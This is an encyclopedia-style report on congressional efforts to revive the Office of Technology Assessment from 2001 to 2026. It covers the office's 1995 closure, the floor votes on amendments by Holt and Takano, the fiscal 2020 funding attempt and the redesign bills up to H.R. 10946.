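# Attempts in Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, 2001–2026

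## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and what would it take to bring it back?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies and reported on them to congressional committees. Congress created it by law in 1972, first funded it in fiscal year 1974 and stopped funding it in 1995, but never repealed the law. Since 2001, members have tried to revive the office through bills, floor amendments and spending proposals. None of these attempts had succeeded as of December 6, 2026, when another bill, H.R. 10946, was pending in the last weeks of the 119th Congress.

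### What OTA did

During the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had no technical experts of their own. Most plans for new technology came from the executive branch, and so did the witnesses who testified about them. The Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher telling the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

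Two existing agencies might have taken on OTA's work. The General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programs and spending for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members, committees and their staff, mostly within hours, days or weeks. OTA's work was slower and more speculative. Its basic function, still written in the U.S. Code, is to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. It spent most of its effort on assessments that took one to two years.

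A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, governed the office. The statute also makes the director a nonvoting member. The chairmanship alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The board chose the director and, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1995), decided whether each proposed study could go ahead and reviewed every report before release.

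A committee chair could request a study personally, or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also request one, as could the director in consultation with the board. In practice, most requests came from a chair and the senior minority member together. Representative Michael Oxley described one request on the House floor in 1995. Congress had passed a law requiring telephone companies to keep their new networks open to legal wiretaps, and the companies and the FBI had very different estimates of the cost. Neither members nor their staff had time to work out whose figures were better, so Oxley asked OTA to do it.

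For its assessments, OTA convened outside panels of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes. The resulting reports laid out options instead of recommending one. In this, OTA deliberately differed from the National Academies, private bodies that also advise the government on science but generally try to bring their experts to a consensus recommendation. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress do not want anyone to tell them what to do and would rather have the choices, with the pros and cons of each.

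The Congressional Research Service counted about 750 OTA products, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, put the total at nearly 800 reports. Full assessments were probably a minority. In fiscal 1994, a year of normal output, OTA delivered 51 publications, including 22 assessments and 27 background papers.

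OTA's last full budget was about $22 million, or $21.3 million after Congress took back $0.7 million during the year. The size of its staff is less certain. Congress capped OTA at 143 "staff employees" from fiscal 1985 to 1995, and OTA reported exactly that number through 1991. The reported figure then jumped to 193 and was 197 in 1994. The Congressional Research Service suspects that OTA had started to count contractors, though it found no consistent measure across the agency's life. OTA's annual report gives "about 200 employees" without explaining the figure, and members of Congress debating the closure spoke of 190 jobs. For employees on the payroll, 143 is the safer figure, and the higher ones most likely count everyone who worked there.

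### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The House and Senate budget resolutions, which guide the spending committees, both called for eliminating OTA. In June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee produced H.R. 1854, a bill to fund the legislative branch for fiscal 1996, with no money for OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job." He argued that CRS and GAO could do the same work, and that a Congress serious about the deficit should begin with its own agencies. Other critics found OTA slow or biased. David Skaggs, a Colorado Democrat, replied that the other agencies had no spare capacity for the work. The same bill cut GAO's funding by 15 percent and kept CRS's funding level.

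On June 21, the House debated whether to save OTA (Congressional Record, 1995). Vic Fazio of California, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, offered an amendment giving OTA $18.62 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, offered a cheaper substitute. It would give CRS an extra $15 million to take over OTA's functions, with about 50 fewer jobs, and pay for this by cutting the rest of the Library of Congress by about $16.6 million.

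The House voted 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's text with Houghton's, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding the amended text to the bill. Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reported that the floor "erupted into controversy." Majority Leader Dick Armey defended the procedure the next day, but House leaders agreed to throw out the result and vote again. Packard told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment, but it passed 220 to 204.

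The House adopted this amendment, though the Congressional Research Service's history wrongly states that it failed. The roll call in the next day's Congressional Record (1995) confirms the adoption, as does a Senate committee report, quoted in the same history, that objects to the amendment the House had adopted.

That Senate committee opposed the House plan, arguing that OTA and CRS worked so differently that merging them would substantially harm CRS. Its own version of the bill abolished OTA. On July 20 Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered a $15 million floor amendment to save the office. His cosponsors included two Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. The amendment would also have required the Librarian of Congress to plan a merger of OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. The Senate voted 54 to 45 against it. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree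 to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from an association of social science organizations, this was a vote to table, which kills an amendment without a direct vote on its merits.

A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to reconcile the two versions, customarily by compromise. This committee drew its members from the subcommittees that had written the bills, and AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) noted that nearly all of the likely Republican conferees had voted against OTA on the floor. On July 27, five weeks after the House had voted to preserve OTA's functions, the conferees agreed to end the office.

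OTA closed on September 29, 1995, as Houghton recorded in a farewell statement, *In Memoriam* (1995). H.R. 1854 never became law, but a second bill, H.R. 2492, did on November 19. That law, U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 53*, provides $3,615,000 for OTA's "orderly closure," limits it to 17 employees, except for severance pay, and gives control of its records and computers to the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings.

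### The law that survived

None of this changed the 1972 act. Section 472 in the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) still reads "there is hereby created the Office of Technology Assessment," and the sections on the board, the director and their powers also remain. The closure provisions appear only as notes beneath the statute.

Congress may therefore be able to reopen OTA by giving it money. The Congressional Research Service is cautious on this point because the 1995 law referred to the office's "abolition," and it suggests that Congress might attach a statement that it intends the old statute to apply. As a precedent, Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body on how federal agencies work, in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million.

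Reviving the office depends on the leaders of both chambers as well as on the committees that control spending. The Speaker would have to appoint six representatives to the board, and the president pro tempore of the Senate would have to appoint six senators. The board would then appoint a director, who would hire staff and find office space. No board has existed since the 104th Congress, and even in that Congress the House never formally appointed its members.

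Restoring the office at its old size would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, since its 1995 budget was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Congress could instead start with a few analysts and add more as committees asked for studies.

### Two routes back

An authorization is a law that creates an agency or permits spending on it, but supplies no money. An appropriation supplies the money for a given fiscal year. OTA still has its authorization but lacks an appropriation.

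Some members have nonetheless introduced bills to reauthorize the office or rewrite the law governing it. Such a bill can address old complaints about OTA by changing who may request a study or how the board works. But members could argue over each change, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a reason this route might fail or take longer. Even if the bill became law, the office would stay closed until Congress separately funded it.

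The more direct route runs through the legislative branch bill, the annual appropriations bill that pays for Congress and its support agencies. It would reopen OTA as the 1972 act designed it. Money for OTA has to come through these stages:

| Stage | What happens there |
|---|---|
| House subcommittee | The Legislative Branch subcommittee drafts the bill under a spending ceiling. A chair who opposes OTA can leave it out. |
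| Full committee | The House Appropriations Committee can add or remove the money before sending the bill to the floor. |
| House floor | Members vote on amendments, but often only on those that the Rules Committee has allowed. In 1995 a printed list fixed both the amendments and their order. |
| Senate | The Senate's own subcommittee, full committee and floor produce a second version, which may have no money for OTA. |
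| Final negotiated text | Negotiators from both chambers settle the differences. Each chamber then votes yes or no on the whole text. |
| President | The president signs or vetoes the entire bill. |

A win at one stage can be reversed at the next, as the House found in 1995. The negotiated text is the hardest to oppose, because a member who wants OTA back can only vote against funding for the whole legislative branch. Often the same vote also covers other parts of the government. For fiscal 2019, Congress combined the legislative branch bill with funding for energy and water projects, military construction and veterans in a single act.

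If the subcommittee leaves OTA out of its bill, supporters in the House can try to add it with a floor amendment. The Appropriations Committee divides its total among its subcommittees, and each subcommittee's bill must fit within its share. Once a bill has used up that share, supporters can add money for OTA only by choosing another agency in the same bill to take it from, a cut called an offset.

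In 1995 the bill was about $26 million below its spending ceiling, enough room for Fazio's $18.62 million. But any addition would have raised the total of a bill that its managers were presenting as a first step toward a balanced budget. Houghton's substitute avoided this by taking money from the Library of Congress, the only agency whose funding the bill increased. Fazio said there was no other way to help OTA "in a revenue-neutral sense."

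The offset also gave members with no opinion about technology assessment a reason to vote no. Packard devoted his first reply to Houghton almost entirely to the Library, which he said would lose 306 full-time employees and a quarter of its cataloging capacity. The Librarian of Congress had telephoned him twice in 24 hours to urge a "no" vote. Fazio asked colleagues not to worry, since the conference committee could make up the Library's loss from the unspent $26 million. The conferees did restore the Library's money, but they dropped OTA.

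## What did Rush Holt, Mark Takano and Bill Foster propose from 2001 to 2018, and how close did the votes come?

Three House Democrats led the attempts to bring OTA back between 2001 and 2018, first Rush Holt of New Jersey and later Bill Foster of Illinois and Mark Takano of California. Holt began with two bills to reauthorize the office, but both died in committee. He and Takano then offered six floor amendments, five for OTA and one for similar work at GAO. The House rejected all six. Takano's last amendment, in June 2018, came closest, losing 195 to 217.

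### Bills without hearings

The Congressional Research Service found no legislation to revive OTA from 1997 through 2000. Holt, a former assistant director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, introduced the first bill, H.R. 2148, on June 13, 2001. It was twenty lines long and would have authorized $20 million a year for fiscal years 2002 to 2007, slightly less than OTA's last full budget. AIP's *Holt Sponsors Bill to Reestablish Office of Technology Assessment* (2001) reported five days later that the bill had 32 cosponsors, including Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee. At a policy symposium a few weeks earlier, former Speaker Newt Gingrich had said he still thought closing OTA was the right decision because of the way the office operated.

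H.R. 2148 eventually had 87 cosponsors from both parties, who together with Holt made up about a fifth of the House. It went to Boehlert's own committee, which never held a hearing on it. Holt tried again in January 2003 with H.R. 125, which would have authorized the same $20 million a year for fiscal 2004 to 2009. That bill had 65 cosponsors, and the committee again took no action.

Since OTA was still authorized, both bills were mainly useful for showing how many members would publicly support its return.

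The Congressional Research Service lists only one Senate bill from these years. In June 2007, Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, included a reauthorization of OTA in a broader energy bill, S. 1602. He proposed $25 million a year for fiscal years 2008 to 2013, the largest annual sum in any of the three bills. The Senate referred the bill to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which took no further action.

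### Holt's floor amendments

A committee can kill a bill by ignoring it, but a member who offers a floor amendment to the legislative branch bill can press for a recorded vote. The member has only a few minutes to make the case for the amendment.

In his first attempt, in July 2004, Holt proposed $30 million for GAO rather than OTA. GAO had begun to produce technology assessments as a pilot project, and Holt told the House that the funding would give Congress the advice it needed without creating a new agency. The money would have come from the Architect of the Capitol's administration account and from the Government Printing Office.

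Jack Kingston, the Georgia Republican who chaired the Legislative Branch subcommittee, was the only member to speak against the amendment. He argued that other bodies already did such studies and that closing OTA had saved $274 million. He also described how the cuts would affect the Architect and the printing office. The House rejected the amendment 115 to 252, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004).

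This was the worst result of the six, although only this proposal would have left OTA closed. Using an existing agency evidently did not win over most members. But Holt also asked for more than OTA's entire last budget, so the vote is weak evidence of how members would have voted on a cheaper version.

At a 2006 House Science Committee hearing on science advice, Holt argued that other agencies had not filled the gap left by OTA. *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican and the first physicist elected to Congress, thought Congress had managed neither particularly well nor particularly badly without OTA.

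Democrats controlled the House from 2007 through 2010, but the Congressional Research Service lists no amendment to fund OTA in those years. The Legislative Branch subcommittee, then chaired by Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida, instead put $2.5 million for technology assessment at GAO into its bills.

Holt returned to the floor on July 22, 2011, after Republicans had retaken the House. He proposed giving OTA itself $2.5 million, an eighth of the annual sum in his old bills, from the House Historic Buildings Revitalization Trust Fund, which he called well funded and little used. *Holt's New Proposal to Restart OTA* (Dupree, 2011) notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists and other scientific, public health and transparency groups had urged members to vote for it.

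Ander Crenshaw, the Florida Republican managing the bill, admitted he had not known much about OTA before speaking to Holt the previous day. He said the amendment was badly timed, given the state of the country's finances. He also wondered why nobody had reopened OTA in 15 years if it was so useful. Holt replied that most members did not know OTA had ever existed, which in his view showed how badly they needed it. On the offset, Crenshaw said the $30 million in the fund was there to protect the health and safety of people in the House's buildings.

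At the end of the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2012* (2011), the presiding member called for a voice vote and judged that the ayes had won. A voice vote reflects only the members in the chamber, and this one took place before 9:30 on a Friday morning. Crenshaw demanded a recorded vote, and less than two hours later Holt lost 176 to 235. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2011) doesn't list members' parties, but matching names to parties gives 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans in favor, with 218 Republicans and 17 Democrats against.

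Holt made his last attempt on May 1, 2014, a few months before he retired from Congress. Nextgov's *House rejects attempt to revive OTA* reported that he proposed the same sum with the same offset, and that the result was worse, 164 to 248. Holt had argued that OTA more than paid for itself. In a press release quoted in io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*, he credited one OTA report with saving over $350 million on Social Security computer systems. By his figure, that saving was about 16 times OTA's last budget.

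Nine Republicans voted with him in 2014, two fewer than in 2011, while the number of Democrats voting "no" rose from 17 to 31.

### Foster's letter and Takano's first amendments

Foster, who also has a doctorate in physics, first appealed to the House leadership. On December 11, 2015, he and 14 other members wrote to Speaker Paul Ryan asking him to restore OTA's funding. Two of the signers were Republicans: Jason Chaffetz of Utah, who had voted for Holt's amendment in 2011, and Blake Farenthold of Texas, who had voted against it. Ryan's support mattered because the Speaker would have to appoint half of OTA's board, but he seemed unlikely to help. Ambrose pointed out that Ryan had cosponsored neither of Holt's bills and had voted against both the 2011 and the 2014 amendments.

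Foster followed the letter with two nonbinding resolutions, H.Res. 605 in February 2016 and H.Res. 849 in April 2018. Each would have expressed "the sense of the House" that Congress should reestablish OTA and restore its funding. The first had 14 cosponsors and the second had 21. Both went to the House Administration Committee, which did not act on either.

Takano took over the floor amendments on June 10, 2016. He kept Holt's figure of $2.5 million but chose a new offset, the Architect of the Capitol's account for "Capital Construction and Operations." He told the House that the cut would not take money from any construction project because this was an administrative account.

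Tom Graves of Georgia, the Republican managing the bill, did not dispute the offset. According to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2016), he argued that GAO was already doing the work and that, with the country $19 trillion in debt, this was no time to restart an old program. He said that he had been two years old when Congress created OTA and that technology had been very different then. Wasserman Schultz answered that nobody wanted to go back to 20th-century technology. She had tried to restart technology assessment inside GAO, but now spoke in favor of an office that belonged to Congress. The amendment lost 179 to 223.

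On July 26, 2017, Takano offered the amendment again, with the same amount of money from the same source. The legislative branch bill was by then part of a larger package, H.R. 3219, which also funded defense, veterans' programs and energy and water projects. The amendment failed 191 to 236, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 219 to House Bill 3219* (2017), with 12 more votes in favor and 13 more against than on his previous attempt.

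### The vote of June 8, 2018

Supporters had a stronger case in 2018. That spring Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified before Congress, and some of the questions showed how little members understood about social media. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had also called for OTA's return, so the idea had some support on the right. On April 17, Takano (2018), in *Testimony to the Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, asked the subcommittee to include money for OTA in its draft of the bill. It did not, though the report accompanying the bill called for an outside study of Congress's needs.

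Takano therefore went back to the floor, with six Democratic cosponsors including Foster. His one-sentence amendment, to be added at the end of the part of H.R. 5895 that funded Congress, cited the 1972 act and appropriated $2,500,000 "for salaries and expenses of the Office of Technology Assessment." It took the money from "a reduction of $3,463,000" in the same Architect of the Capitol account as before.

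The cut was $963,000 larger than the new spending. The text Takano filed with the Rules Committee in May already had this gap, and nobody explained it on the floor. One possible reason is that congressional budget rules apply to how quickly agencies will spend money as well as to how much they receive. An office pays salaries within the year, while money for buildings may be spent more slowly, so a sponsor may have to cut more than a dollar from the building account to offset a dollar of salaries. This is only a guess. Takano's 2016 amendment had cut the same account by exactly $2.5 million.

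The House debated the amendment late on June 7, although Nextgov's *Bid to revive Capitol Hill tech office fails* (2018) reported that it did not. The House had set aside ten minutes, and the floor log kept by LegiStorm (2018) shows the debate starting at 10:54 p.m. and ending by 11:01.

Rodney Frelinghuysen, the New Jersey Republican who chaired the full Appropriations Committee, stood in for the subcommittee's chairman. He said that Congress should study the need for an agency before re-creating one, and that GAO already did most of what Takano wanted. Takano welcomed the study but called it only a first step, and he predicted that many Republicans would vote with him. Tim Ryan of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, also spoke in favor.

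The same pages of the Congressional Record (2018) show that a bill is much easier to amend when its manager agrees. That night Frelinghuysen accepted amendments providing $250,000 for fellowships for wounded veterans and $500,000 for the House's employee assistance office, and another banning the purchase of plastic straws. The House adopted all three by voice vote. On Takano's amendment, the presiding member ruled that the noes had won, and Takano demanded a recorded vote.

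The House held that vote the next morning, as the last of three in a row, and gave members two minutes to vote. Takano lost 195 to 217. Fifteen Republicans voted with him, including Greg Walden of Oregon, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Elise Stefanik of New York, who headed an Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats. Some of the Republicans with the strongest interest in technology voted no, including Will Hurd of Texas, who chaired a subcommittee on information technology, and Darrell Issa of California, a former technology entrepreneur.

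Six Democrats also voted no: Lou Correa, Eliot Engel, Josh Gottheimer, John Larson, Stephen Lynch and Richard Neal. Engel, Larson and Neal had all supported Holt's amendment in 2011.

Republican support was unstable between the 2011 roll call and the one in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2019* (2018). Only four of the 11 Republicans who had backed Holt in 2011 voted in 2018, and two of them, Mo Brooks and Walter Jones, switched to no. Five Republicans who had opposed Holt in 2011, including Walden, switched to yes. Eight of the 15 Republicans who voted yes in 2018 had entered the House since 2011.

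### How close the votes came

The table lists all six floor votes. The last column gives the fewest members who would have had to switch from no to yes for the amendment to pass, given that a tie defeats an amendment.

| Vote | Sum | Offset | For–against | In favor | Party split (D = Democrat, R = Republican) | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004, Holt | $30 million, for GAO | Architect of the Capitol's administration account; Government Printing Office | 115–252 | 31.3% | — | 69 |
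| July 22, 2011, Holt | $2.5 million | House Historic Buildings Revitalization Trust Fund | 176–235 | 42.8% | For: 165 D, 11 R. Against: 17 D, 218 R | 30 |
| May 1, 2014, Holt | $2.5 million | House Historic Buildings Revitalization Trust Fund | 164–248 | 39.8% | For: 155 D, 9 R. Against: 31 D, 217 R | 43 |
| June 10, 2016, Takano | $2.5 million | Architect of the Capitol, Capital Construction and Operations | 179–223 | 44.5% | — | 23 |
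| July 26, 2017, Takano | $2.5 million | Architect of the Capitol, Capital Construction and Operations | 191–236 | 44.7% | — | 23 |
| June 8, 2018, Takano | $2.5 million | Architect of the Capitol, Capital Construction and Operations (cut of $3.463 million) | 195–217 | 47.3% | For: 180 D, 15 R. Against: 6 D, 211 R | 12 |

After the 2018 vote, Foster took comfort that more members had voted for OTA than in 2017, and Takano's chief of staff made the same comparison in Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The gain was only four votes. The margin of defeat shrank from 45 to 22 mainly because 19 fewer members voted no, and the total number voting fell by 15.

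The comparison with 2014 is more informative, because 186 Democrats and 226 Republicans voted in both 2014 and 2018. The "yes" side gained 31 votes, 25 from Democrats and six from Republicans, so most of the progress since Holt's last attempt came from persuading or replacing reluctant Democrats. If every Democrat voting in 2014 had supported Holt, he would have lost by 195 to 217, the same result as Takano's in 2018.

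Takano lost the 2018 vote by 195 to 217, and there were few Democrats left to win over. Twelve switches would have given him a 207 to 205 win, but only six Democrats had voted no. The other six switches would have had to come from Republicans, raising their yes votes from 15 to 21 of the 226 who voted. Fifteen members did not vote, but only seven were Democrats, and adding their votes would still have left him short, with 202.

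If Takano's amendment had passed, the House's version of the bill would have included $2.5 million for OTA, about a ninth of the agency's last budget, without adjusting for inflation. The House passed H.R. 5895 later that day by 235 to 179 (House Democratic Cloakroom, *Friday, June 8, 2018 Daily Floor Review*, 2018), and it became law on September 21 after negotiations with the Senate. Takano's money would have had to survive those negotiations. In 1995, OTA had won on the House floor but did not survive negotiations with the Senate.

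## What has been tried since 2019, and where does it stand?

In May 2019, the House Appropriations Committee put $6 million for OTA into the fiscal 2020 legislative branch bill. House leaders pulled the bill before a floor vote because of a dispute over members' pay, and the final law had no money for the office. No later attempt has come as close to reopening it. Mark Takano and his allies have introduced four bills to rename and redesign OTA. Three died in committee, and the fourth, H.R. 10946, will expire unless Congress passes it before January 3, 2027.

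### The $6 million for fiscal 2020

Democrats won the House in November 2018, and Tim Ryan, who had spoken for Takano's amendment that June, became chairman of the Legislative Branch subcommittee. The committee's new bill, H.R. 2779, included $6 million for OTA from the start, so supporters no longer had to amend a hostile chairman's bill and find an offset. That was more than twice what Takano had asked for in 2018, and about 18 percent of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

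Ryan said the office would "help Congress understand technology developments" and lead to better policy (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The committee's Republicans did not oppose the money outright. Jaime Herrera Beutler of Washington, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wanted to wait for the NAPA study of Congress's need for science advice, which was due that fall. She also complained about cost, saying "we keep adding, adding, adding" to government.

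Some of OTA's old opponents had changed their minds. Bob Inglis, a former South Carolina Republican who had spoken against OTA on the House floor, told Cahlink that he had been "rather dimwitted on science" at the time. Jerry Taylor had helped plan how to dismantle agencies like OTA as a young staffer at the libertarian Cato Institute, and he now belonged to a coalition trying to revive OTA. But neither man had a vote in Congress, and Newt Gingrich still thought OTA had given "inadequate and often bad advice."

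House leaders planned to pass the legislative branch bill, which included the OTA money, as one division of a larger package, H.R. 2740. In June they withdrew the whole division over congressional pay, an issue unrelated to OTA. Members of Congress are due an automatic cost-of-living raise each year, but Congress had blocked it every year since 2009. The committee's bill left out the usual language blocking the raise, and Democrats from competitive districts did not want to vote for a bill that would raise their own pay.

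The House passed H.R. 2740 on June 19 without including H.R. 2779, and never voted on H.R. 2779 separately. One Congressional Research Service report mistakenly calls H.R. 2779 "House-passed", but the bill got only as far as the House calendar. The House therefore held no 2019 vote to compare with its 2018 rejection of Takano's amendment. The OTA funding would probably have survived a floor vote, since Democrats now had about 235 seats and only six Democrats had voted against the amendment the year before.

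The Senate committee's version, S. 2581, came out in September and appears to have contained nothing for OTA. The NAPA study followed that fall and, according to AIP, recommended building up GAO and CRS instead. On December 20 the president signed the final act, P.L. 116-94, which had no money for OTA. The full House had not voted for the $6 million, which weakened its negotiators' claim to the money.

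### The modernization committee's recommendation

In July 2019 the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress unanimously approved a set of proposals that included reestablishing an "improved" OTA, FedScoop reported. The House had set up the committee that January, with six members from each party, to suggest ways to improve how Congress works. A later recommendation from the same Congress called for more policy staff, including at "a restored Office of Technology Assessment."

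The select committee could not write legislation, so other members had to act on its ideas. In March 2020 the House adopted many of them in H.Res. 756 but left OTA out. According to the R Street Institute's *What's in the House's Modernization Legislation?*, much of the resolution ordered reports and surveys or reorganized services such as human resources. A House resolution binds only one chamber and cannot appropriate money, so it could not have reopened OTA, but it could have endorsed reopening it, as Foster's two resolutions had tried to do.

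The Levin Center's *ModCom Recommendations* (2024) lists the OTA recommendation as "partially implemented," although Congress had neither funded the office nor appointed a board. The label may refer to the growth of technology assessment at GAO.

In 2023 the House Administration Committee created a Subcommittee on Modernization to carry out the select committee's remaining recommendations. Unlike the select committee, it could write bills. Takano's 2023 redesign bill went to the parent committee, which made the subcommittee an obvious place to consider it. The House Subcommittee on Modernization's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) lists five hearings in two years, including one on CRS and one on GAO, but none on OTA. The subcommittee chose to advance two other bills, one on CRS's access to federal data and one on replacing printed copies of an annotated Constitution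 with digital ones, and the House passed both.

The parent committee, the Committee on House Administration, has continued to work through the recommendations, but its *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*, which runs to mid-2026, does not include the one on OTA.

### Requests for money since fiscal 2021

No annual spending law since 2019 has funded OTA, and there are few signs that anyone in Congress asked for the money. No request, committee text or amendment is known for fiscal 2021, 2022 or 2023. This is surprising because Democrats still controlled the House when it drafted those three bills, and Ryan still chaired the subcommittee. He may have decided that the Senate would not agree, or that the NAPA study had settled the matter, but his reasons are not on record.

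Congress did fund the select committee's other ideas. The fiscal 2021 law created a Modernization Initiatives Account, which received $2 million a year for fiscal 2021 and 2022 and $10 million a year for fiscal 2023 to 2025. The $34 million total is more than five times what the committee had proposed for OTA. The account pays mainly for new tools and services for the House, so it would have been an awkward way to fund an office that serves both chambers.

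Republicans took back the House in January 2023, and no proposal is known for fiscal 2024. In written testimony dated April 17, 2024, Takano asked the Legislative Branch subcommittee for $6 million for fiscal 2025. The subcommittee did not provide it, and no proposal is known for fiscal 2026. In April 2026, during the fiscal 2027 appropriations cycle, an outside organization published a paper on OTA. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) cites that paper for the amount most recently sought, still $6 million. No member is known to have offered an amendment.

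This list may be incomplete, because members send the subcommittee many requests that never become public. A floor amendment would be much harder to miss, so Takano's amendment of June 2018 seems to be the last time the House voted on money for OTA.

### What the redesign bills would change

The redesign bills would amend the 1972 act rather than replace it. The 2023 version, H.R. 5055, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and treat any mention of OTA in other laws as a reference to the renamed office.

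Many of the changes respond to complaints that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee when OTA closed, told Cahlink that he had worried more about the timing of its work than the quality. One OTA report on energy appeared about six months after Congress finished a major energy bill. Walker thought some of the report's policy options were better than those in the new law.

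H.R. 5055 would direct the office to provide information "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible" while remaining rigorous. Staff could release preliminary findings before finishing a study. They could also brief members, talk with them informally and give technical help on legislation without review by the Technology Assessment Board, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise. *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a summary from Rep. Mark Takano's office, calls these "Congressional Research Service-style deliverables," so the sponsors accept that some of the work would resemble what CRS already does.

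Members could also ask for "objective policy options" for reaching a goal they had chosen themselves. OTA's reports had also laid out options, but for questions that a committee or the board had posed.

The largest change in H.R. 5055 would let every committee and all 541 members of Congress, including the six nonvoting members from the territories and the District of Columbia, request a study. Under current law, a request from Congress has to come through a committee chair or the board. The Federation of American Scientists blames OTA's closure on too few members ever using it, and this change could help with that.

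The office could not accept every request, so the bill adds rules for choosing among them. A member would submit a request to the board for review. The office would then decide whether to do the study, and could give priority to subjects the board considered most important. This would give the staff more power than in the old OTA, where the board decided which studies went ahead. The office would also have to tell members, as far as practicable, how it reached its decision.

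Another rule, meant to prevent favoritism, would require the office, "to the greatest extent practicable," to do equal numbers of studies for members of each party. It doesn't specify how to count a request from a committee, or a joint request from a Democrat and a Republican, which was the usual kind at the old OTA. If one party made far fewer requests, the office might also have to turn down useful work to keep the numbers even.

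The board would keep its size and even party split, but the Speaker and the House minority leader would jointly choose the representatives, and the Senate majority and minority leaders would jointly choose the senators. This would give the minority a real say, but either leader in a chamber could block its appointments by refusing to agree.

Several smaller provisions deal with openness and staffing:

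- The office would have to publish the findings of completed studies, which the current law only permits. The law's existing exceptions, such as for security, would still apply.
- The director could hire scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research institutions for limited terms. Takano's summary compares this to a program at the National Science Foundation.
- The office would have to coordinate with CRS and with GAO to avoid "unnecessary duplication." The bill doesn't say who would settle a disagreement about which agency should do a study.
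- The board would hold a meeting at least once a year where any member could propose subjects. It would also report to the House and Senate Legislative Branch subcommittees each year on how many requests the office had received and what it had done with them.

The annual report could help the office survive by showing the people who control its budget how much Congress uses it. Unlike Holt's bills, H.R. 5055 does not specify a budget.

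### Sponsors of the earlier versions

Takano and Foster introduced the first version, H.R. 4426, in September 2019, while the $6 million was still under negotiation. *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment* (Martin, 2019) reported that Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, were sponsoring it in the Senate. Tillis also sponsored the 2023 Senate version, with Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat.

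The table's totals include each bill's main sponsor and its cosponsors. The figures for the first two House bills come from LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) and LegiScan (2022), and those for the third come from AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023).

| Introduced | Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Outcome |
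|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2019 | H.R. 4426 | 51 | 1 | Died in House Administration Committee |
| February 2, 2022 | H.R. 6573 | 32 | 0 | Died in House Administration Committee |
| July 27, 2023 | H.R. 5055 | 12 | 0 | Died in House Administration Committee |
| July 27, 2023 | S. 2618 | 1 | 1 | No action after introduction |

The number of House sponsors fell from 52 to 32 to 12, compared with 88 for Holt's 2001 bill. Lack of time does not explain the fall, since H.R. 5055 was open for cosponsors for 17 months, longer than either of the other two recent bills. The fall does not necessarily mean that 40 House members turned against OTA, because the number also depends on how hard sponsors recruit. Members who see no chance of a hearing have little reason to spend time recruiting.

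The 2022 version failed even though Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. The committee responsible for it had a Democratic chair and could have held a hearing without Republican support.

### H.R. 10946

Takano introduced the latest version on October 29, 2026, with Foster, Sean Casten of Illinois, Don Beyer of Virginia and Jay Obernolte of California. Obernolte is the first Republican to sponsor a House version since 2019. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, ran a video game company before entering politics, and chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024. He argued that better technical advice would help Congress deal with complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation."

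The bill, now called the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, keeps the main ideas of H.R. 5055, including coordination with GAO and CRS. Will describes two provisions that the 2023 text lacked. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and experts on leave from other institutions could serve for no more than one year.

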